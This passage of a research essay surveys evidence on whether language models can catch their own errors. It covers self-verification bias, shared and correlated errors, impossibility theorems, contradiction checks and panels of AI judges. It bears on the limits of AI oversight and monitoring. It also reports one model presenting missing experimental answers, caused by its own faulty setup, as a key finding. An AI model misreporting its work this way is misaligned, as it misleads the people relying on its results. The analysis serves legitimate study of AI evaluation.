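A more important difference is which questions each comparison includes. When a model judges its own errors, it has got every question wrong. When it judges another model's errors, it may know the right answer to many of the questions and can easily reject the wrong one. Jin and colleagues describe adjusting for the verifier and for the author of the answer, but not for whether the verifier could answer the question itself. Roytburg and colleagues used only questions that the judge had got wrong, whichever model wrote the answer it was judging.

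A made-up verifier shows how much this matters. It has no self-preference at all, and accepts 85% of wrong answers to questions it can't answer and 40% of wrong answers to questions it can. Suppose it could answer half of the questions that other models got wrong:

| | Own errors | Other models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can't answer | 100% | 50% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 85% | 62.5% |
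| Odds of acceptance | 5.7 | 1.7 |

The ratio is 3.4, well within the range that Jin and colleagues found, even though the verifier's judgments do not depend on who wrote the answer. A test for bias towards a model's own work has to remove this effect, but people who rely on self-verification cannot, because the model checks only its own errors.

So the two studies can both be right. Models accept their own errors far more readily than other models' errors, perhaps largely because they lack the knowledge or skill to see what is wrong. Jin and colleagues' other tests support this explanation. Models that answered the questions again without seeing their earlier answers mostly repeated the same error, which a preference for their own text cannot explain. The verdicts also depended surprisingly little on the image. When the researchers replaced it with a similar one, models still accepted 66.4%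 of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones.

The failures persisted when the models used their own verdicts as feedback. After five rounds of answering and checking, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and the verifier had approved them. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers.

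The acceptance rate of 71.0% may not be typical of other subjects. In a separate comparison of five models, the rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones. All six models in the main study were also small, so the results don't show how the effect changes with scale.

### Frontier models on real work

Most of the models in these experiments are now old or small, and most of the tasks have short answers. The research group Epoch AI has tested much stronger models on longer work. In its October round, six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand, using the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

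Hong (2026) described a new round in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two named in the title. The October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). These results measure the quality of the work, not how well the models judge it.

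Two of the October failures nevertheless suggest how a model could misjudge its own work without being biased towards it. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. A model that can't distinguish a cluttered chart from a clear one while drawing it may not be able to while judging it either. In the other failure, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its setup contained everything it needed to recognise the fault, but it presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

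## Whether a consistent error can be seen from inside

GPT-6 Astra could have found the fault in its own experiment, but some arguments from statistics, learning theory, logic and probability theory seem to show that a model cannot detect an error it makes consistently. Each argument does rule something out, but it rests on premises that language models only partly meet.

### A shared error looks like higher quality

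Suppose a model scores the same answer several times. Each score is a sum:

score = true quality + shared error + individual error

Each score is the sum of the true quality, an error shared by all the judgments, and an individual error that varies between them. If the true quality is 8, the shared error is 0 and the individual errors are +0.5, −0.5 and 0, the scores are 8.5, 7.5 and 8. If the true quality is 5 and the shared error is 3, the same individual errors give the same scores. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the scores alone, and more judgments with the same shared error would not help. Statisticians call the shared error non-identifiable.

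Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove in general that scores from a panel of AI judges cannot separate an answer's quality from an error the judges share. The proof is that adding any amount *h* to the quality and subtracting *h* from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. The same algebra applies whether the scores come from several models or from one model asked repeatedly. A shared error that adds the same amount to every answer's score does not affect which answer a model picks as best, but an error that varies between answers can, as when every judgment gives longer answers three extra points.

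Disagreement between the judgments can even be misleading. Let *J* be the number of judgments, σ² the variance of each judgment's error and ρ the average correlation between those errors. If the judgments have no other differences in their baseline, then

variance of the average's error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

For four judgments with σ² = 1, this gives:

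| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two columns always add up to 1. As more of the error is shared, the judgments agree more and their average gets worse. Someone who knew σ² could work out the shared part from the disagreement, but measuring σ² requires knowing the true quality.

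The proof leaves two ways to detect a consistent error, which are to use an outside standard or to add an assumption. Statisticians have long added assumptions. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) estimates how accurate several classifiers are from their predictions alone, and *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four data sets. But methods of this kind typically assume that, given the right answer, the classifiers err independently of one another. That assumption fails when the classifiers share errors, which is the case at issue here.

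An outside standard must also be accurate. If researchers use one stronger model's scores in place of true quality, any noise in those scores looks like an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards with unrelated errors would solve this problem, and they tried two AI judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

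The argument is sound, but it covers only what can be learned from the scores. A different kind of check may not share the error. For example, a model that always drops the same minus sign when solving an equation may notice the mistake when it substitutes the solution back. The proof does not show that any error is common to every check a model might run.

### How much repeated agreement proves

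Developers often treat agreement between repeated answers as a sign that the answer is right. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* with 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They asked the models science questions from GPQA and competition problems from AIME, each 50 times. Agreement predicted whether the most common answer was right, but weakly, with a rank correlation between 0.20 and 0.59.

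The figures for GPQA show how agreement and accuracy can come apart:

| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of these models but no more accurate than the mini version. When at least four-fifths of its answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong almost half the time. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every person who asked, even though they had written their own prompts. A smaller test of Anthropic's models, with 48 questions and 10 answers to each, had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its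 high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's.

Some of GPQA's answer keys may be wrong, so these error rates are probably a little too high. The models tested also lacked the long reasoning of current ones. But stronger models still make consistent errors. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of the American law school admission test, GPT-5 got two of 77 questions wrong, and taking the majority of five answers corrected neither. Tan and colleagues found that errors a model repeats in every sample stay as frequent or become more frequent as models grow.

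Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find the source of the false agreement. They used other runs to estimate which wrong answers GPT-4.1 tends to give to each question, then simulated independent draws with those tendencies. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. In five open models, it reproduced practically all of it. Most false agreement therefore looks like the result of repeatedly sampling a model that has a fixed preference for one wrong answer. Asking the model again measures that preference more precisely but does not show whether the preferred answer is true.

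Changing a question can expose some consistent errors that repeating it does not, because the model's answers then disagree. Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 of the GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in every order for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's did for 35%. Some of the agreement between repeated answers had therefore come from an option's position rather than its content. A model can run this check on itself without knowing the correct answer.

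### Learning from true statements alone

The scores in these examples come from a model that has already been trained. An earlier question, from learning theory, is whether the training data contain enough information to tell true statements from false ones.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study this with a game that dates back to 1960s work on language learning. There is a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. An opponent secretly picks one world and recites its true statements in any order, so that each one eventually appears. After each statement, a learner guesses which world was picked. The learner identifies the world "in the limit" if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it stays with the right one, whether or not it can tell that it is right.

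In Karbasi and colleagues' version, a detector receives the same recital and can check whether a given language model would produce any particular statement. It must settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement. They prove that this is possible for exactly those lists of worlds in which a learner could identify the world itself, and very few lists qualify.

An example with statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on shows how detection fails. In World 1 only statement 1 is true, in World 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on. In one further world, every statement is true. The model under test produces every statement, so it is free of error only in that last world. The opponent repeats statement 1 until the detector reports that the model makes errors, which it must eventually do because this might be World 1. The opponent then repeats statement 2 until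 the detector reports errors again, then does the same with statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so this is the world where all of them are true, yet the detector wrongly reports errors infinitely many times.

True examples can show that a learner's guess is too narrow, because one that the guess excludes will eventually appear, but they can never show that it is too broad. If a model classifies every true statement and a few false ones as true, no set of true examples will reveal the errors.

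Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a list in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, and they state that no detector exists for it. This is a mistake, though it does not affect the theorem. The learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has heard. If the secret world is the even numbers, 2 appears eventually, and the guess is right from then on. The example shows instead that true statements alone can be enough when the truths follow a pattern that excludes the broader alternatives.

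Detection becomes possible for every countable list when errors are labelled. The opponent now presents all statements, true and false, and labels each one. The detector checks whether the model would produce any statement labelled false, and flags the model as soon as it finds one. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. But the detector in the proof never has to judge a statement itself, because every false statement is eventually labelled. The result shows that labels supply the missing information, but leaves open how well a detector could generalise from a limited number of them.

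The game assumes that all the training text is true, but real text contains unmarked falsehoods, which make learning harder. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) lists many studies that extend identification in the limit to false or missing examples. Real text also contains corrections, such as an encyclopedia's list of common misconceptions, which help because they in effect label errors. A model trained on the web has therefore not learned from positive examples alone, even before any human feedback.

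The standard of success is also extreme. The detector must correctly decide whether the model *ever* produces a falsehood, in every world on the list and for every order in which the true examples are recited. A detector could catch 999 of every 1,000 false statements and still fail. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying an easier task, in which the detector only has to notice when the share of false output exceeds a threshold. Their theorem rules out a guarantee based on true examples alone, but gives no estimate of how many errors a trained model will miss.

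### Why no checker is universal

Other arguments rely on self-reference. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Since a language model is a program, these results might seem to imply that it cannot detect some of its own errors.

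These proofs show that no checker can correctly judge every sentence about itself. One such sentence is "The checker will not accept this sentence." If the checker accepts it, the sentence is false, so the checker has accepted a falsehood. If the checker does not accept it, the sentence is true, so the checker has failed to accept a truth.

It follows that every checker gets some case wrong, but not that there is a case every checker gets wrong. A person or a second checker can look at the first checker's verdict and tell whether the sentence about it is true. Turing's theorem is limited in the same way. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but we can still recognise that a program which prints one word and stops will stop. Undecidability cannot be a property of a single yes-or-no question, because either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers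 "no" will get it right.

The errors that matter in practice, such as wrong dates, faulty integrals and misread scans, are not designed around how the checker works. A general limit on checking also doesn't rule out checking particular cases. No program can decide every mathematical statement, but proof checkers verify individual proofs line by line.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of such theorems and draw a similarly limited conclusion, that the results from logic rule out 100% guarantees. They also warn that some theorems make implicit assumptions that restrict their use. They put non-identifiability in its own category because more data of the same kind cannot supply the missing information.

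One of the theorems they list, by the logician Martin Löb, bears more directly on self-evaluation. Informally, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that its own reasoning is sound, while an inconsistent one can because it can prove anything. So a system's endorsement of its own reasoning is poor evidence that the reasoning is good, even if the system can find many of its individual mistakes.

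### A coherent forecaster trusts itself

Probability theory has a similar result about self-endorsement. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody could offer them a set of bets that they consider fair but that are certain to lose them money overall. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated.

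The theorem is about a person who forecasts rain for the next day, sees what happens, and forecasts again, always from the same initial beliefs updated by what they have learned. Someone then picks out a set of days by any rule that does not look ahead, for example all the days with a forecast near 30%. Let *π* be the average forecast on the first *k* days of the set and *p* the share of those days on which it rained. If the set is infinite,

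p − π → 0 as k grows, with probability 1.

The probability in the last phrase is the forecaster's own, so the theorem shows only that the forecaster is certain of being calibrated, not that they will be.

Dawid regarded this as a problem for coherence. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think tomorrow's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. The maximum exceeds it on 80 of 100 days. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the chance of 80 or more was below one in a billion. But by those same beliefs, each day was an independent coin toss, so the record gives them no reason to change tomorrow's forecast. A sensible person would adjust the forecasts. Dawid shows that doing so is incoherent, but he recommends it anyway.

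The forecaster can learn from the data and still be unable to detect patterns that their assumptions rule out. Suppose they believe that rain on one day has no bearing on the next, and they start by treating every overall frequency of rain as equally likely. After *r* rainy days out of *n*, their forecast is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it rains every second day, the forecast settles at 50%, which matches the overall frequency, even though it never rains on the day after a rainy day. This pattern is plain in the record, but the forecaster can't come to believe in it by updating because they gave it zero probability at the start.

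Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be immune to miscalibration, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can be. For any forecaster, Oakes constructed a climate in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. In a simpler version, it rains on every day when the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and on no other day.

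Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, strengthened the result. Dawid had replied to earlier critics that such sequences of weather are negligible, since coherent forecasters with computable beliefs give them a total probability of zero. Belot showed that by another standard measure of size, from topology, a given forecaster fails on all but a rare set of sequences. He asks whether it can be rational to be certain of success at a task one fails in most possible cases.

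Belot's criticism is a good reason not to take a coherent forecaster's confidence at face value. It is weaker evidence that such a forecaster will fail, because "typical" here does not mean probable. In Oakes's climate and in Belot's proof, the weather depends on the forecasts in a way that makes them fail, which is not true of real weather.

The theorem does not transfer directly to language models. It assumes that the forecaster learns the outcome of each forecast before making the next one, while a model answering a series of unrelated questions usually doesn't learn whether its earlier answers were right. It also assumes perfect memory and a single set of beliefs that obeys the laws of probability. The statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out in a published comment on Dawid's paper that no human could even write such beliefs down. Language models don't have such beliefs either. *Toward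 a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of models' internal beliefs, tested four inequalities that link conditional beliefs to beliefs about individual statements. At most 0.206% of cases satisfied all four in any combination of model and subject.

Incoherence is a defect, but for detecting errors it is also an opportunity, because a model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere.

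### Errors that leave a contradiction

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. In one pair, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72 and the second is that it is larger. If a model judges each claim separately, there are four possible outcomes:

| Claims the model accepts | Correct? | Error visible without the answer? |
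|---|---|---|
| Only the true one | Yes | No error |
| Both | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | Yes |
| Only the false one | No | No |

If a model accepts both contradictory claims, even someone who knows no arithmetic can tell that it is wrong. Accepting only the false claim, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip, is a worse mistake, but the model still accepts one claim and rejects the other, as it would if it were correct. They prove that no statistic of the unlabelled verdicts can reveal how common flips are, because exchanging "true" and "false" in the answer key turns every flip into a correct pair without changing the verdicts. This is the shared-error problem applied to yes-or-no judgments.

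Counting contradictions therefore gives a minimum number of errors but no maximum. Gorbett and colleagues developed the method to find errors that two models share, though the same logic applies to a single model. The minimum is least informative for consistent models. If a model is trained to give opposite verdicts on opposite claims, almost all its errors are flips, in which it misjudges both claims without contradicting itself.

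An invented example shows how such training could remove the evidence of errors without removing the errors. A model judges 1,000 pairs, then goes through training that makes it consistent but teaches it no new facts. Wherever it used to accept both claims, it now accepts one of them, and is right half the time:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the true claim | 800 | 860 |
| Accepts both | 120 | 0 |
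| Accepts only the false claim | 80 | 140 |
| Correct verdicts out of 2,000 | 1,720 | 1,720 |

Accuracy is 86% both before and after the training. Before it, an observer could identify 120 pairs as certain to contain an error. Afterwards the observer can identify none, and the number of undetectable flips has risen from 80 to 140. Yet the false acceptance rate has fallen from 20% to 14%.

Checks on probabilities work in the same way and can catch subtler conflicts. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that a news source is careful. It gives the source's report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The report's overall chance of being true must then be

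0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%.

If the model gives 85% when asked directly, at least one of its numbers is wrong. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, using invented records for which he could calculate the right probability. He measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Gap between direct answer and own calculation | Distance of direct answer from the truth | Large gaps (over 0.5) in 130 tests |
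|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 20 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 32 |

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of at most 0.1. A model could therefore find many of its less reliable answers without any outside information. Part of this relationship is guaranteed by arithmetic:

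gap ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the calculation

A large gap between a model's direct answer and its calculated one means that at least one of them is far off, but it doesn't show which. Gemini's direct answers were usually less accurate than its calculated ones, while the reverse was true for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. A gap of zero doesn't show that either answer is right, because both can be wrong by the same amount.

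Potash also worded some of the questions in three ways. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini's gaps tended to persist across wordings, so asking it again in different words would not remove much of its inconsistency.

Some evidence suggests that models become more consistent as they scale. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared how much models changed their probabilities after new evidence with how much they should have changed them, given their other probabilities. The correlation between the two rose from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion. These models were trained only to predict text, and an earlier study found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so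 the trend may not hold for the largest assistants.

If it does hold, the effect on self-evaluation depends on whether accuracy keeps pace. In Potash's results, accuracy did not quite keep pace. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was 78% smaller than Claude Haiku 5.5's, but its distance from the truth was only 32% smaller. The two models come from different companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about scale itself. It does show how the gap can become less useful as a sign of error. GPT-6.1 Sol had a large gap in only two of 130 tests, and where its answers were almost perfectly consistent, they were still 0.25 from the truth on average.

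## Whether a second model catches what the first one misses

When a model's wrong answers are consistent with one another, comparing them won't reveal the errors, so the obvious next step is to ask a different model. A second model helps only to the extent that it errs on different items. If both models have learned the same wrong date for a bridge, the second will mark that date as correct.

### How often both models accept the same error

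Suppose two models judge the same set of false claims. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be their false acceptance rates and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is zero if one model's mistakes are no guide to the other's. Gorbett and colleagues give the share of false claims that both models accept:

joint false acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the other term is the extra overlap from correlation. If the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%, the product is 0.5%. The square root is about 6.5%, so a correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points. The two models cannot both accept more than 5% of false claims, because the second accepts only 5% by itself.

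| Correlation | False claims both accept | Second model's errors that the first exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

A checker's average error rate can therefore be misleading. Out of 1,000 false claims, the first model accepts 100, and at a correlation of 0.3 the second accepts about 25 of those 100. The second model accepts 5% of false claims overall, but about 25% of those the first model has already accepted.

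Low correlation isn't enough either. A checker whose errors are independent of the first model's, but which accepts 30% of false claims, would leave 3% undetected, more than the 2.5% left by the more accurate checker with correlated errors.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

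More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong, even after adjusting for shared developers. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while a shared developer added only 2.2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 6.6, and a shared architecture added 7.6. Models from different developers can still make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

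In another test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the gaps between each model's ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that takes account of accuracy and of the probabilities a model gives to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Then

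similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 80%. Unrelated models would agree on the right option 64% of the time and on a wrong one about 1.3% of the time, for a total of 65.3%. If the two models actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

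Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy. Nine judge models also gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlations between similarity and marks were still 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

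Newer results are mixed. Ding found that models from different developers made the same confident errors more often than chance would explain. But *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense questions with a misleading cue and found that the pairs that failed most alike were weaker open models. Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. This may reflect its accuracy more than any independence, because a model that rarely fails has few chances to fail together with another.

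Even if models' errors become more alike with scale, fewer of them may get past both models. Suppose, as an invented example, that two small models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2. Two large models each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.5. The share of false claims that both accept falls from 7.2% for the small pair to 2.6% for the large pair. But when one model accepts a false claim, the chance that the other also accepts it rises from 36% to 53%, so the second check catches a smaller share of the errors that reach it. A stronger model may likewise catch a smaller share of its own errors.

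### Some wrong answers are more tempting

Both studies compare real models with imaginary ones that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Real test questions often have one wrong option that looks much better than the rest. If that option attracted 75% of all wrong answers, and the two others 15% and 10%, models that erred independently would still agree on

0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 60%

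of their shared failures, which is the Helm figure.

Some evidence supports this objection. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found that the wrong option people chose most often in reading tests was also the models' favourite on 54% of the questions, compared with 35% by chance. More capable models may also be more likely to choose tempting wrong options. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies, when a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters made errors in Arabic, it chose near-matches much more often than unrelated options, while the version with 270 million parameters spread its errors evenly, as if guessing. Larger models could therefore agree on wrong answers more often simply because they no longer guess at random.

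Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar to each other on harder questions. This doesn't show whether similarity rises when one wrong option is especially tempting, because a hard question can have several equally plausible wrong options.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. For every pair among 18 models, they used the other 16 to estimate how hard each question was and how attractive each wrong option was. From these estimates, they calculated how often the pair would fail together, and choose the same wrong option, if their errors were otherwise independent. The models agreed more often than this, by a statistically significant margin. Judges also tended to be too generous to models that shared more of this excess agreement with them, with correlations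 of about 0.5 on a broad academic test and 0.45 on mathematics.

Tempting options therefore can't explain all of the agreement. It's unclear how much they do explain, because the method counts any option that attracts most models as tempting, even if they only learned the same mistake from similar training data. The second model misses the error either way, but the cause affects which remedy to choose, since an answer that also tempts people may get past a human reviewer too.

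### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues studied joint false acceptance directly in 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets and covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from a text and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers asked each model whether each claim was true and, without having it reason first, recorded the probability of "Yes". They also trained probes on each model's internal states.

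If models judge pairs of claims in which exactly one claim is true, we can find some of a single model's errors without an answer key, and also some errors that two models share. When two models both accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on how often both models accept the false claim. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. An observer without the answers can be certain of only 6 of the 10 shared errors.

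How much the bound reveals depends on how readily the models answer "Yes". At their normal thresholds, many of the models did so too readily, and the bound detected 71–98% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. When the researchers raised the thresholds so that the outputs accepted no more claims than the probes did, the bound detected only 30–78%. At these higher thresholds, 8–37% of the claims that two typical models both accepted were false on three of the datasets, but the bound could establish only that 2–11% were false.

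Probes shared fewer errors than the models' own answers did. The table splits joint false acceptance into the formula's two terms for two kinds of probe. One uses the difference between a model's average internal states for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

| What the researchers read | Joint false acceptance | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation |
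|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, matched to difference probes | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Difference probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Outputs, matched to logistic probes | 14.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Logistic probes | 8.8% | 4.6% | 4.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came from higher accuracy. The part due to correlation hardly changed, so reading the models' internal states did not make their errors more independent. When two probes judged the same claims, disagreement between them revealed only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate probe accepted.

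Developers often choose a checker from another model family in the hope that it will err differently. Across all pairs, this lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with difference probes and from 0.42 to 0.35 with logistic ones. But two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. The table leaves them out:

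| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference probes:** correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Expected from independent errors | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Joint false acceptance | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| **Logistic probes:** correlation | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Expected from independent errors | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Joint false acceptance | 8.4% | 8.4% |

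Pairing models from different families reduced how often both accepted work they should have rejected by about one percentage point with one kind of probe and not at all with the other. The one-point reduction was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more from testing particular pairs than from checking who made the models.

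Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to find the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 within a dataset but fell to about 0.65 on unfamiliar datasets. It worked equally well when it read the internal states of only one of the two models. Logistic probes trained to recognise truth, without any examples of shared errors, did better, at 0.90. For finding shared errors, reading one model's internal states more accurately helped more than comparing it with another model.

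### When models judge each other's solutions

This near-absence of a family effect does not necessarily conflict with the larger verifier gains that Lu and colleagues found across families, because the two studies compare different things.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote a solution and another judged it. A model's own errors are those that seemed plausible to it, so replacing self-verification with any other checker removes much of the overlap. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, neither model had written the claims, and the same-family pairs already consisted of two different models, so switching families could remove less overlap.

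The studies also differ in their tasks and in how the models judged. Lu and colleagues' verifiers reasoned in writing, and the gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where a checker can use a different method from the solver. An immediate "Yes" or "No" about a fact depends mainly on what each model has learned, which may be much the same across families. Some of Lu and colleagues' gains may also have come from weaker solvers in other families. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims with no solver, so solver strength could not have affected their results.

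Across the studies, how similar two models are matters more than whether they belong to the same family. Lu and colleagues found that even between models from different families, verification helped less when their solutions were more alike.

So a second model can clearly improve on self-checking even if its family makes little difference. Researchers would have to test the same pairs of models on both tasks to settle how much family matters. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more correlated on answers that models wrote than on fixed claims, but they didn't test this.

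### Why adding judges stops helping

A developer could also ask many models and combine their verdicts. If *J* judges make equally large errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging *n* independent judges would:

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

This effective number of judges follows from the variance formula for repeated judgments with a shared error. As *J* grows, it approaches 1/*ρ*:

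| Judges | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.39 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) separates judges' lasting biases from the random variation in each judgment. Averaging the scores of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 judges with independent biases would. It also cuts random variation to 29% of one judge's, so the panel's scores look much steadier than a single judge's but are almost as biased.

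The middle column of the table is close to what Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently on items of similar difficulty, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

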